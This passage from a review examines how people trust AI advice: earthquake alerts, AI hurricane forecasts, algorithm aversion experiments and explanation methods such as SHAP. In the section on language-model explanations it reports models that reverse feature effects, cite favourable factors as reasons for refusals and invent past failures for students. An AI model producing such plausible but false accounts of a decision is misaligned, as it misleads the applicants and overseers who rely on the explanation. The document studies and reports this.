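About 8 million people felt at least moderate shaking. Only 1% of them were in areas that got a Take Action alert, and the alert arrived 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking there reached that strength. The system's magnitude estimate had stopped rising at 6.04, so the area for the Take Action alert was too small. Most of the 8 million had already received a Be Aware alert, and many would have noticed it because the earthquake struck at lunchtime. At night, with phones silenced, most would have slept through it. The system's 99% precision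 does not measure this failure.

### What people did when the phone went off

Each alert came with a short survey, and 67,056 people near the Sea of Marmara answered it. Half said the alert arrived before the shaking, 27% during it and 23% after it. Timing depended mostly on distance from the epicentre. Most people within 50 kilometres got the alert too late, while those between 80 and 320 kilometres away, who were mostly in less danger, usually got it in time.

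Mousavi and colleagues report that 46% of the responses were "active", but more than half of those were sharing the alert, which may help others but doesn't protect the person sharing it. About 21% of all responses were the recommended action, to drop to the ground, take cover and hold on. Another 36% were responses such as waiting or looking for information, and 18% were doing nothing. Even so, people did more than in earlier studies, including one from Japan in which up to 54% took no action. Memories of the 2023 disaster probably contributed to the difference.

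Getting under a table takes a few seconds, so it would be worth doing even if most alerts were false. Other responses can be dangerous. At least 359 people were injured in the Istanbul earthquake, mostly because of panic rather than building damage. The survey can't show whether the alerts calmed people or added to the panic.

People who receive an earthquake alert but feel no shaking seem surprisingly forgiving, even though the alert was false from their point of view. In *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), Google's account of more than 1.5 million survey answers worldwide, about 15% of respondents felt no shaking. Of these, 79% still called the alert very helpful, compared with 85% of all respondents. After the Marmara earthquake, people who felt nothing were more likely than others to say they would trust the next alert less. Even so, only 398 of them said this, while 1,022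 said the alert had made no difference to their trust.

Those alerts resemble the unnecessary but understandable warnings in Lees and Lee's driving simulator, which drivers also forgave. There was an earthquake, and anyone could confirm it on the news within minutes. An alert sent when there was no earthquake might harm trust much more, and the survey answers don't show how people react to one. The answers also come only from people who chose to respond, and people annoyed enough to turn the alerts off may not have done so.

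Late alerts seem to damage trust more than unnecessary ones. Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, used Google's Gemini model to sort 511 posts on X about the Marmara alerts. People who got an alert after the shaking tended to call it inaccurate, even if its details were correct, and to say they trusted the system less. But when the researchers checked Gemini's work, most posts it had labelled "after shaking" were about alerts that never came, so the result may reflect missed alerts more than late ones. Of the 35 posts that criticised the system, four complained of too little warning and the rest came from people who had expected an alert and got none.

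That is the opposite of the laboratory pattern, in which false alarms did more damage than misses, but people notice when an earthquake comes without an alert. Most of the researchers on both Marmara studies work for Google, which has an interest in the results, although they openly report that the Take Action alerts failed.

### How AI weather models reach the public

AI weather models have improved quickly, but their output rarely reaches the public directly as a warning. At the US National Hurricane Center, human forecasters read the output of many models, compare it with measurements from aircraft and satellites, and write the official forecast. An opaque model therefore has two sets of users: the forecasters, who see its output, and the public, who see only the official forecast.

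Traditional models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, while AI models learn from decades of past weather. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models pick up patterns too subtle for a person to extract. A specialist can't follow how such a model predicted a storm's track, although few could trace a physics model's millions of calculations by hand either.

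The center began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025, including an experimental one from Google DeepMind. In 2026 it added the DeepMind model to some of its "consensus aids", which combine forecasts from several models. Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations, gave these dates in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Brown praised the AI models' track forecasts for Hurricane Isaias, which struck the southeastern United States in October 2026, but warned that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Specialists then have to decide which models to rely on.

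How well they do this is disputed. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. The National Hurricane Center's own review of 2025 found that its official track forecasts beat most models, but DeepMind's did slightly better at short range. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports center data that put DeepMind ahead of the official forecast in 2025 for tracks, and for storm strength at most lead times. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that in the 2026 season through September 6, DeepMind had a smaller average track error than the official forecast and every other publicly available model.

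If so, the specialists would have made better track forecasts on average by copying one model. They seem to have relied on it too little, but this was a reasonable mistake in 2025, because nobody could know in advance that a new model would stay accurate for a whole season, and a bad forecast for a single storm can lead to deaths. The specialists may also have been right to override the model for some storms, which the average would not show. Researchers could check this by counting how often the specialists' changes to the model's forecast moved the track closer to the storm's actual path. By late 2026, with two seasons of results, the case for giving the model more weight is much stronger.

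Forecasters have an advantage over nurses responding to sepsis alerts because they know within days where a storm went and can score every model against its actual path. They can use a model's record to learn when to trust it, even if its forecasts come without explanations.

Hogsett says forecasters constantly need to understand why an AI model produced its result, and expects researchers to have better answers in a few years. *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* reports interviews with 16 National Weather Service forecasters about new AI tools for severe storms, including how much the model's training, inputs, performance and developers mattered to them. The forecasters built up trust over time. Slides by McGovern (2025) list what forecasters worry about, including models that are too "black-boxed", storms too rare to appear often in the training data,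 and colleagues who rely on a model outside the conditions it was built for. Rare storms are a serious worry because a good track record on ordinary weather is the least reliable guide to how a model will handle them.

### Whether the public trusts AI forecasts

People say they trust AI weather forecasts much less than traditional ones. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults. About 80% said they would be confident making decisions with forecasts from physics-based models, compared with about 40% for AI forecasts. About 78% thought the physics-based forecasts were accurate, compared with 45% for AI.

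Some of that gap reflects ignorance rather than distrust. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* also reports that about a fifth of people said they didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, while fewer than 1% said this about physics-based ones. So among people who gave an opinion, about 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate. Edward Pope, who led the research, calls this "rational scepticism", since the public had no AI forecasts from the Met Office to judge. That seems fair, because people were rating something they had never knowingly used.

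People's behavior may be a better guide to their trust in AI than their stated opinions. YouGov's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), a poll of 1,100 US adults, found that only 5% thought algorithms were more reliable than human meteorologists, while 28% thought humans were more reliable and 45% rated them equally. Yet 65% got their forecasts from weather apps, many of which run with little human involvement. Among these app users, 91% called the forecasts very or somewhat accurate, compared with 93% of those who watched forecasts on television.

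In an emergency, people's opinion of AI may matter less than their opinion of whoever issues the warning. In the same poll, 69% rated the National Weather Service trustworthy and 3% rated it untrustworthy. After the Met Office's red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, 96% of people surveyed in the area knew about it, and 97% of those said they had acted on it. Acting on a heat warning can be as simple as closing the curtains, so the same people might respond less readily to a warning to leave home.

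## How errors change the use of AI recommendations

A loan officer who uses an AI system sees a recommendation on every application, and some of these recommendations will be wrong. An applicant the system rated as safe might stop paying after three months. The officer then has to decide how much weight to give the next recommendation, usually without knowing why the earlier one was wrong.

People often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's if they haven't seen the algorithm make mistakes, which psychologists call *algorithm appreciation*. Those who have seen its mistakes often abandon it for a less accurate human, which is called *algorithm aversion*.

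### Abandoning a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read past students' applications and predicted each student's performance as a percentile among classmates.

Most participants started with 15 practice rounds. After each round, some saw the model's error, some saw their own, and some saw both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for 10 more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

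The model forecast better than the participants but still performed poorly. Its forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own, so more than eight in ten of the model's forecasts missed the target. Anyone who watched it for 15 rounds saw it miss many times.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were far less likely to bet on it than people who had not. They were also less confident in it, with those who saw only the model's results rating their confidence at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 in the control group. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on themselves. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both the model's forecasts and their own saw the model do better. As a group, those who saw both were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its forecasts.

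The result held in another task where the model's advantage over people was much larger. People ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Participants without practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only about six correctly. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and would have got two. Participants also thought that people were better than models at learning from mistakes, which may have made their own errors seem more forgivable.

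The people who saw only the model's errors had some excuse, because they knew that it typically missed by about 23 percentile points but not that they themselves would miss by about 27. The people who saw both sets of errors could compare them, but they had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) examines letting people adjust the forecasts instead.

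### Preferring an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The researchers told half of them that the advice came from an algorithm, and the other half that it was the average guess of earlier participants.

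The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

Weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and moves to 153 has gone halfway to the advice, which counts as a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when the same advice was labelled as people's. Logg and colleagues found similar gaps when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 versus 0.21) and how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 versus 0.26). On average, 119 researchers asked to predict the result of the dating experiment expected people to give more weight to advice from people.

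People still gave the algorithm too little weight. In another experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314 people. They should have adopted it outright because it was so much better than a single guess, but they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward it.

Professionals changed their answers even less in response to advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them for the government. The professionals largely ignored advice from any source, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The study scored only three forecasts, but the result suggests that loan officers or doctors may not take advice as readily as the volunteers in most experiments.

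### How both findings can be true

Logg's participants never found out how accurate the algorithm was. In Dietvorst's experiments, people without that information also preferred the model or were about evenly split, so the two sets of results agree about new users. A loan officer in the first week with a system is in a similar position to Logg's participants. By the second year, the officer will probably have seen the system make errors, as some of Dietvorst's participants had. Seeing errors doesn't always lead to aversion. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people continued to prefer a computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

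People also judge an algorithm differently depending on what they compare it with. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without practice rounds, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in oneself. In medicine, *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) found that patients preferred a human when the human and the AI had equal records, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew it was better. This finding came from reanalysing data that other researchers had taken as proof that patients always prefer a human.

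The task also matters, though perhaps less than expected. Logg and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, which seems reasonable because friends know their taste. Yet people preferred the algorithm in the dating experiment, which was also about taste. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of situations. After learning something about the algorithm, many moved toward it, but many others didn't.

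### Which errors people notice

An error can change behaviour only if someone notices it. Dietvorst's participants saw the right answer within seconds, but a loan officer may wait months for a default. If the system recommends declining an applicant who would have repaid, and the officer agrees, nobody will find out about the error.

People who don't notice an AI's errors can perform worse than they would without it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying. Those who relied on a poor AI adviser without knowing how accurate it was did worse than they would have alone. Telling them its accuracy brought their performance back up. Participants had expected too much of AI, which partly explains why they relied on the poor adviser.

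People can also notice errors without feedback if they can see the evidence themselves. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from 0 to 100 after reading each applicant's CV and an AI system's score. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. People's ratings differed from the accurate scores by 14.7 points on average and from the wrong ones by 26.9.

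Hunsicker and colleagues think surprise explains much of this. People said the wrong scores were further from what they had expected, and statistically this accounted for all of the fall in trust but less than half of the change in ratings. Some of the remaining change in ratings may be due to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The evidence on surprise is weakened by the fact that people reported it after rating the applicant, since someone who has just given a rating far from the system's score is likely to call the score unexpected.

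The participants also moved away from accurate scores, which Hunsicker and colleagues count as too little trust. But a score counted as accurate if it was close to the average rating of six graduate students, and reasonable people can disagree about a CV. Explanations did not help participants catch the low scores.

### When a system keeps making the same mistake

The pattern of a system's errors can matter more than their number. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people in the UK to decide from lists of symptoms whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or the tropical disease dengue. Participants answered before and after seeing advice from two AI tools. One tool was trained on equal numbers of patients with each disease, while about 90% of the patients in the other's training data had dengue. This *class imbalance* made the second tool diagnose dengue too often. The researchers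 selected the cases shown to participants so that each tool was right exactly half the time.

| | Balanced tool | Dengue-heavy tool |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (switching to correct advice) | 55% | 12% |
| Relative self-reliance (keeping a correct first answer) | 58% | 75% |

Participants rejected far more of the dengue-heavy tool's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Von Felten and colleagues see this as underreliance by people who had spotted a systematic error. That may be unfair, because the instructions said that dengue was very rare and that Europe had reported only six locally acquired cases, so a tool that kept diagnosing it would have looked broken. Many of its correct answers were presumably dengue too, since the test cases contained far more dengue than a British clinic would see, and rejecting them was sensible given the instructions.

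The tool's bias still affected them. As the experiment went on, people using the dengue-heavy tool became more likely to answer "dengue" even before they saw its advice, while people using the balanced tool became less likely to. The researchers connect this with *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. They found little neglect of dengue's rarity at the start, but their own figures seem inconsistent with that, since people gave roughly 63 dengue answers for every 100 colds before seeing advice. The biased tool seems to have made an existing mistake worse, even among people who rejected most of its advice.

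### The timing of errors

*Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, an article from the research centre TRR 318 at Paderborn University, describes an experiment in which people's trust fell as an AI system's advice got worse. When the advice improved again, trust did not return to its original level. Bank staff may therefore continue to doubt a faulty model's recommendations after the bank has fixed it.

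Von Felten and colleagues cite evidence that people who form a good first impression of an AI system later accept more of its wrong advice. If a system handles easy cases first, people could then trust it too much on difficult ones.

### Errors on easy and hard cases

An error on a case the user finds easy can reduce trust more than an error on a hard one. The user can see the easy error without waiting for feedback, and may conclude that a system that fails at something so simple can't be trusted with anything harder. This conclusion is often wrong, because different tasks are hard for software and for people. A model might miss an obvious typing error in an applicant's income and still predict defaults better than a loan officer.

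*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) examines how difficulty affects compliance. Students steered a ship on a screen to avoid another ship, and an automated aid recommended which way to turn. In the second of two experiments, with 56 students, the aid was right on 24 of the 32 problems that required a turn. The researchers made the aid err more often on harder problems, where the safer direction was less obvious.

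| Difficulty | Aid's error rate | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 27% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 41% | 64.3% |

The researchers had expected students to depend on the aid more when a problem was hard. They think the students instead depended on it less because its errors had reduced their trust. The aid never made a mistake on an easy problem, so the experiment can't show how much such a mistake would have reduced trust.

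Students could partly tell good advice from bad, following 75% of the correct recommendations and 57% of the wrong ones. But they would have done better by following every recommendation. Assuming that students who rejected the advice turned the other way, they chose the better direction on about 67% of the problems, while the aid was right on 75%. Half of the students saw how confident the aid was, but this made no significant difference to compliance.

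In the first experiment, the aid gave 72 students correct advice on 28 of 32 turns, and they followed 72% of that correct advice. They followed 82% of correct recommendations to turn right but only 61% of those to turn left. The navigation rules they had just learned favoured turning right. Correct advice can therefore look like an error when it contradicts a rule the user knows.

### When better advice changes only some decisions

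When a system is more accurate, people may use it more for some decisions but not for others. In *Knowing When to Pass* (Elder, Canfield and colleagues, 2024), participants decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games. Some had a highly reliable AI adviser, some had a less reliable one, and a control group had none. The advice improved participants' decisions, but they gave it too little weight.

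Participants with the more reliable adviser followed more of its recommendations not to bet, but were no more likely to follow its recommendations to bet. The payments rewarded taking risks, so many participants were probably inclined to bet anyway, and only advice not to bet gave them a reason to act differently. Similarly, if a loan officer's bonus depends on the number of loans approved, the recommendations to decline could be the ones that change the officer's decisions.

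### Following bad advice at one's own expense

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that people followed advice labelled as coming from an AI even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often cost them money and harmed other people.

*Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023), an earlier outline of the project, describes the game. In each round, a player can keep a sum of money or hand all of it to a partner, which triples it. The partner then keeps everything or returns half. A player who hands over $10 gets back either $15 or nothing, so handing it over makes money on average only if the chance that the partner will return half is above two in three. In one round, the player also receives advice based on the partner's past decisions. The researchers present this advice as coming from an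 expert or an AI.

Suppose the partner has kept the money in four of the last five rounds and the AI recommends handing it over. If the partner's past behaviour is a good guide, following the advice would lose the player $7 on average. If the AI instead recommends keeping the money when the partner has always been honest, a player who follows the advice misses out on $5 and the partner misses out on $15.

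The researchers treat following such counterintuitive advice as overreliance, partly because the player has never seen the AI get anything right. This differs from accepting advice that turns out to be wrong, since nobody can know in advance what the partner will do. A Dutch student thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), used a simplified version of the game and found no significant difference in how often people took advice from ChatGPT and from another participant, so the tendency may be less specific to AI than the original result suggests.

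### Aversion now that people use chatbots

More recent experiments mostly show people accepting too much wrong advice. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes one in which participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had chosen because it was usually wrong on the questions asked. Participants got 27% of the questions right without the chatbot and 9% with it. The rate at which they said they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. Paying them for correct answers raised accuracy to only 16%. The article also mentions research at Wharton, a US business school, in which people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time.

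In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), people who compared photographs of faces with an AI's help performed much worse whenever the AI was wrong. However, mistakes had no consequences in those experiments, so participants had little reason to check the AI's answers.

In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (2026), the AI always recommended the answer that the participant had not chosen. With a neutrally presented AI, participants switched to its answer 24.2% of the time when it was wrong and 26.3% of the time when it was right, so they usually kept their own answers but could barely tell good advice from bad. Presenting the AI as socially perceptive raised these rates to 32.3% and 39.4%.

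People in von Felten's experiment and the Paderborn one still turned against systems whose errors they noticed. Users may be less likely to turn against chatbots that make errors, because a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one and users often can't check it on the spot.

### Whether to drop a system after one error

Suppose a loan officer working alone judges 65% of applications correctly, and the bank's AI system has judged 800 of 1,000 correctly, or 80%. If the system gets the next one wrong, its accuracy barely changes, falling to 79.9%. But if the officer then stops following it, the next 100 decisions will include about 35 mistakes instead of 20.

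One error matters more when the system has no record. Suppose it is new, and the officer thinks it equally likely to be a good system that is right 80% of the time or a poor one that is right 55% of the time. The officer should expect it to be right 67.5% of the time, slightly better than working alone. A poor system makes an error 45% of the time and a good one only 20%, so after a single error the chance that this is a good system drops from 50% to 31%:

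(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.31

The system's expected accuracy is now about 63%, below the officer's 65%, so it is reasonable for the officer to go back to their own judgment, at least until there is more evidence. But if the officer had initially been 90% sure that the system was good, its expected accuracy after one error would still be 75%. It would take four errors in a row to bring it below 65%.

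This defence doesn't apply to most of the people in Dietvorst's experiments who saw both sets of forecasts. They had seen 10 or 15 forecasts from each source rather than one, and the model had usually been more accurate.

An error can also be a good reason to reject some of a system's advice and follow the rest. Suppose 20 of every 100 applicants are self-employed. The system is right about 40% of them and 90% of the others, or 80% overall. The officer is right about 65% of both groups.

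| What the officer does | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 80 |
| Stops using the system | 65 |
| Ignores it only for self-employed applicants | 85 |

The self-employed make up a fifth of the applicants but account for 12 of the system's 20 errors. The officer cannot see this pattern in an opaque system or infer it from one bad recommendation. The bank would have to find it by comparing past recommendations with how the loans turned out, though it cannot know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

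## Types of explanation and how they could help a user catch errors

If the bank's panel showed reasons for its recommendation, the loan officer might catch a mistake before lending the money, rather than months later when the borrower defaults. But the reasons would have to include something the officer could check, and many kinds of explanation don't.

Most explanations of opaque models are *post hoc*: separate software works them out after the model has produced its output. Five types are common.

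*Feature attribution* shows how much each input raised or lowered the output. A loan officer might see that the length of the loan added 12 points to the estimated risk of default and that the applicant's savings subtracted 4. If the explanation also lists an income of $3,000 but the payslip shows $30,000, the officer has found a typing error.

An *image heat map*, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If the map highlights a smudge outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to doubt a diagnosis of lung cancer. But the map does not show how the model used the highlighted parts. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Some clinics already use heat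 maps to check software that reads chest X-rays. Rajpurkar, who tested such maps at Harvard Medical School, calls them "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions" in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

An explanation can also show *similar past cases* and how they turned out, like the photographs of meals in Buçinca's experiment. If the panel shows five similar applicants who defaulted, but all five were unemployed and this one has a steady job, the officer can discount the comparison. The software selects the cases by its own measure of similarity, so they may share little with the applicant that matters to a banker.

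A *counterfactual* describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. For example, the system would have recommended approval if the loan had run for 24 months instead of 48. This helps an applicant who wants to reapply. An officer who learns that another $20 of income would have reversed the recommendation knows that it was a close call. Usually many different changes would reverse the result, and the software picks one. A counterfactual also describes only the model's behavior, so the applicant may be no more likely to repay a shorter loan.

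A *narrative explanation* is a written rationale, usually from a language model. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) includes one that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a declined loan applicant. The narrative lists the 48-month repayment period as the main factor against the applicant, compared with about 18 months among approved applicants, and lists credit history as a factor in the applicant's favor.

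### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The most widely used attribution method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, before any information about the patient is included, then adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. Because the change can depend on the order, SHAP averages each input's change over every possible order.

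A hypothetical sepsis model has two inputs, the patient's lactate and pulse. It predicts a 10% risk of sepsis given neither input, 30% given only that lactate is high, 20% given only that the pulse is fast, and 50% given both.

| Order | Lactate adds | Pulse adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 20 points (30% to 50%) |
| Pulse first | 30 points (20% to 50%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
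| Average | 25 points | 15 points |

The two averages add up to 40 points, the whole rise from 10% to 50%. For any number of inputs, the value for input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(S) is the prediction when the model is given only those inputs. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, this fraction is always ½, so lactate gets ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 20) = 25.

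The 25 points SHAP assigns to lactate are easy to misread. Without the lactate result, the model's prediction would fall by 30 points, from 50% to 20%. The numbers differ because high lactate and a fast pulse together add 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits those 10 points equally between them. A nurse looking at "lactate 25, pulse 15" can't see that the combination mattered.

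Most real models also have too many inputs for the full calculation to be practical. Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, so software often estimates the values. One common shortcut treats the inputs as independent. Lactate and pulse tend to rise together in very sick patients, so the shortcut can test the model on combinations that hardly ever occur.

The nurse couldn't tell from even perfect SHAP values whether the patient has sepsis, because a false alert and a true one could have the same values, such as 25 and 15.

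### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output, and *plausible* if it sounds right to the reader. The fact-checking thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes both from *utility*, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals.

Faithful explanations can sound absurd. If a model raises a patient's score mainly because someone ordered a blood test at 3 a.m., the faithful explanation is the time of the order, which few doctors would find convincing.

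A plausible explanation can be wrong even when it closely matches a model's outputs, because a simpler stand-in model can reproduce most of those outputs from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in it, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

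Rudin goes further and says that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", since an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. This is true of any explanation simpler than the model, but the argument doesn't show how wrong a particular explanation is or whether the error matters to the user. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that different methods can also give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. The doctor then has to decide which explanation to believe as well as whether to believe the model.

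People tend to judge an explanation by how plausible it is because that is all they can see. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried a model that suggests treatments. The psychologists trusted the model more because it listed the factors for and against each suggestion, much as they would have themselves. A model that suggested the wrong treatment but gave textbook reasons for it would have earned the same trust.

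### When a language model writes the explanation

To explain another model's prediction, a language model typically receives the applicant's details, the prediction and a table of SHAP values, and turns them into a coherent account. It does not observe how the other model made the prediction. If something in the table contradicts common sense, the most coherent account may be one that states the opposite of what the table shows.

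Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how often language models reverse the direction of a feature's effect when explaining a decision. Five models each explained 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, schooling and law school admission, using the three largest SHAP values for each decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction right 98.6% of the time, GPT-4.1 94.4%, and GPT-4o mini 71.2%. With three features per explanation, GPT-4o mini reversed an average of nearly one reason per explanation, while Sonnet reversed about one reason in every 24 explanations.

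In 86% of the reversals across all five models, the explanation presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. The researchers call these errors "plausible falsehoods". In the promotion data, having one to five years' experience always helped the employee, but GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, explaining that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. A 10% risk of failing was enough to assign a student to remedial classes, so some students were assigned even though all three of their main features pointed towards passing. Two of the language models then generated explanations that cited invented past challenges for students who had never failed a class.

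The errors also affected some groups more than others. More women than men in the promotion data had one to five years' experience, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. Removing sex from the prompt would not fix this, because work history triggers the error. The researchers found no such gaps between groups with Sonnet or GPT-4.1, so using a better language model does fix it.

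Developers can also check the draft explanation automatically. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one program extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the draft and compares them with the SHAP table. Another sends corrections back to the language model that wrote the draft. This can make the text match the table, but the table only summarizes the model being explained. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that an explanation from a stand-in model may not truthfully explain the original.

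A language model can explain its own answers, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) repeats the argument that the model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no access to information about how it reached that answer. Such explanations still carry some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 language models to make judgments from short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain their answers. Other language models then predicted how the same model would judge a similar case that differed in one or two details. Seeing the explanation cut their wrong predictions by 11% to 37%, depending on the model.

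Mayne and colleagues still found much of that benefit when they substituted explanations from an unrelated language model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations cut errors by 35.9%, and the substitutes cut them by 31.7%. An explanation from another model can therefore be a decent guide when the two models weigh factors similarly, but a model trained on loan records may weigh them very differently from a language model.

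Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of "not taking active measures", but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

### Checking the answer more cheaply than solving the case

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. In the paper's example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Finding a path can take a long time, but a person can check the drawn one in moments by following it.

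Suppose a maze takes ten minutes to solve, a path takes one minute to check, and the AI's path is right for 80 of 100 mazes. Someone who checks every path and solves only the 20 failures gets every maze right in 300 minutes, instead of the 1,000 it would take to solve them all. Without the path, they must either trust the AI blindly or solve every maze themselves.

An AI that is usually wrong can still help if the user can reliably check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy and an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the remaining 90% of images alone, which raises accuracy to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

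Small changes to the question can make the same explanation useless. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, a person shown the path to its chosen exit would still have to find the other two routes to check the answer. The usefulness of highlighted text also depends on the question. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't show that the review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

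For most high-stakes predictions, as with the film review, the explanation doesn't let the user check the answer. The loan officer can't verify that an applicant will default, whatever the panel shows, because it hasn't happened yet. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier experiments and found only five in which the explanation allowed checking. Those five were also the only tasks in which explanations clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone. Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed checking while knowing the results, so the pattern is weaker evidence than if they had judged without knowing them.

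Their argument does allow that an explanation can expose a bad reason, as with the smudge outside the lung. But this is rare, because a model often errs for reasons that look sensible. A bad reason also doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, so the radiologist still has to read the scan from scratch.

People depend on an explanation being faithful when they can check the inputs but not the answer. Suppose the screen gives a pulse of 150 as the reason for an alert, and the nurse finds that the sensor has slipped. Dismissing the alert makes sense only if the pulse really did drive the score. Fok and Weld's conclusion that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision therefore seems wrong for the nurse, though it is true of the maze, where a valid path is valid however the AI found it.

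### When the explanation persuades instead

An explanation can also change decisions just by being present. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which adding an explanation raised trust in the AI's recommendations, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. People may assume an AI that gives reasons is competent, or they may notice the reasons that fit what they already believed and explain away the others.

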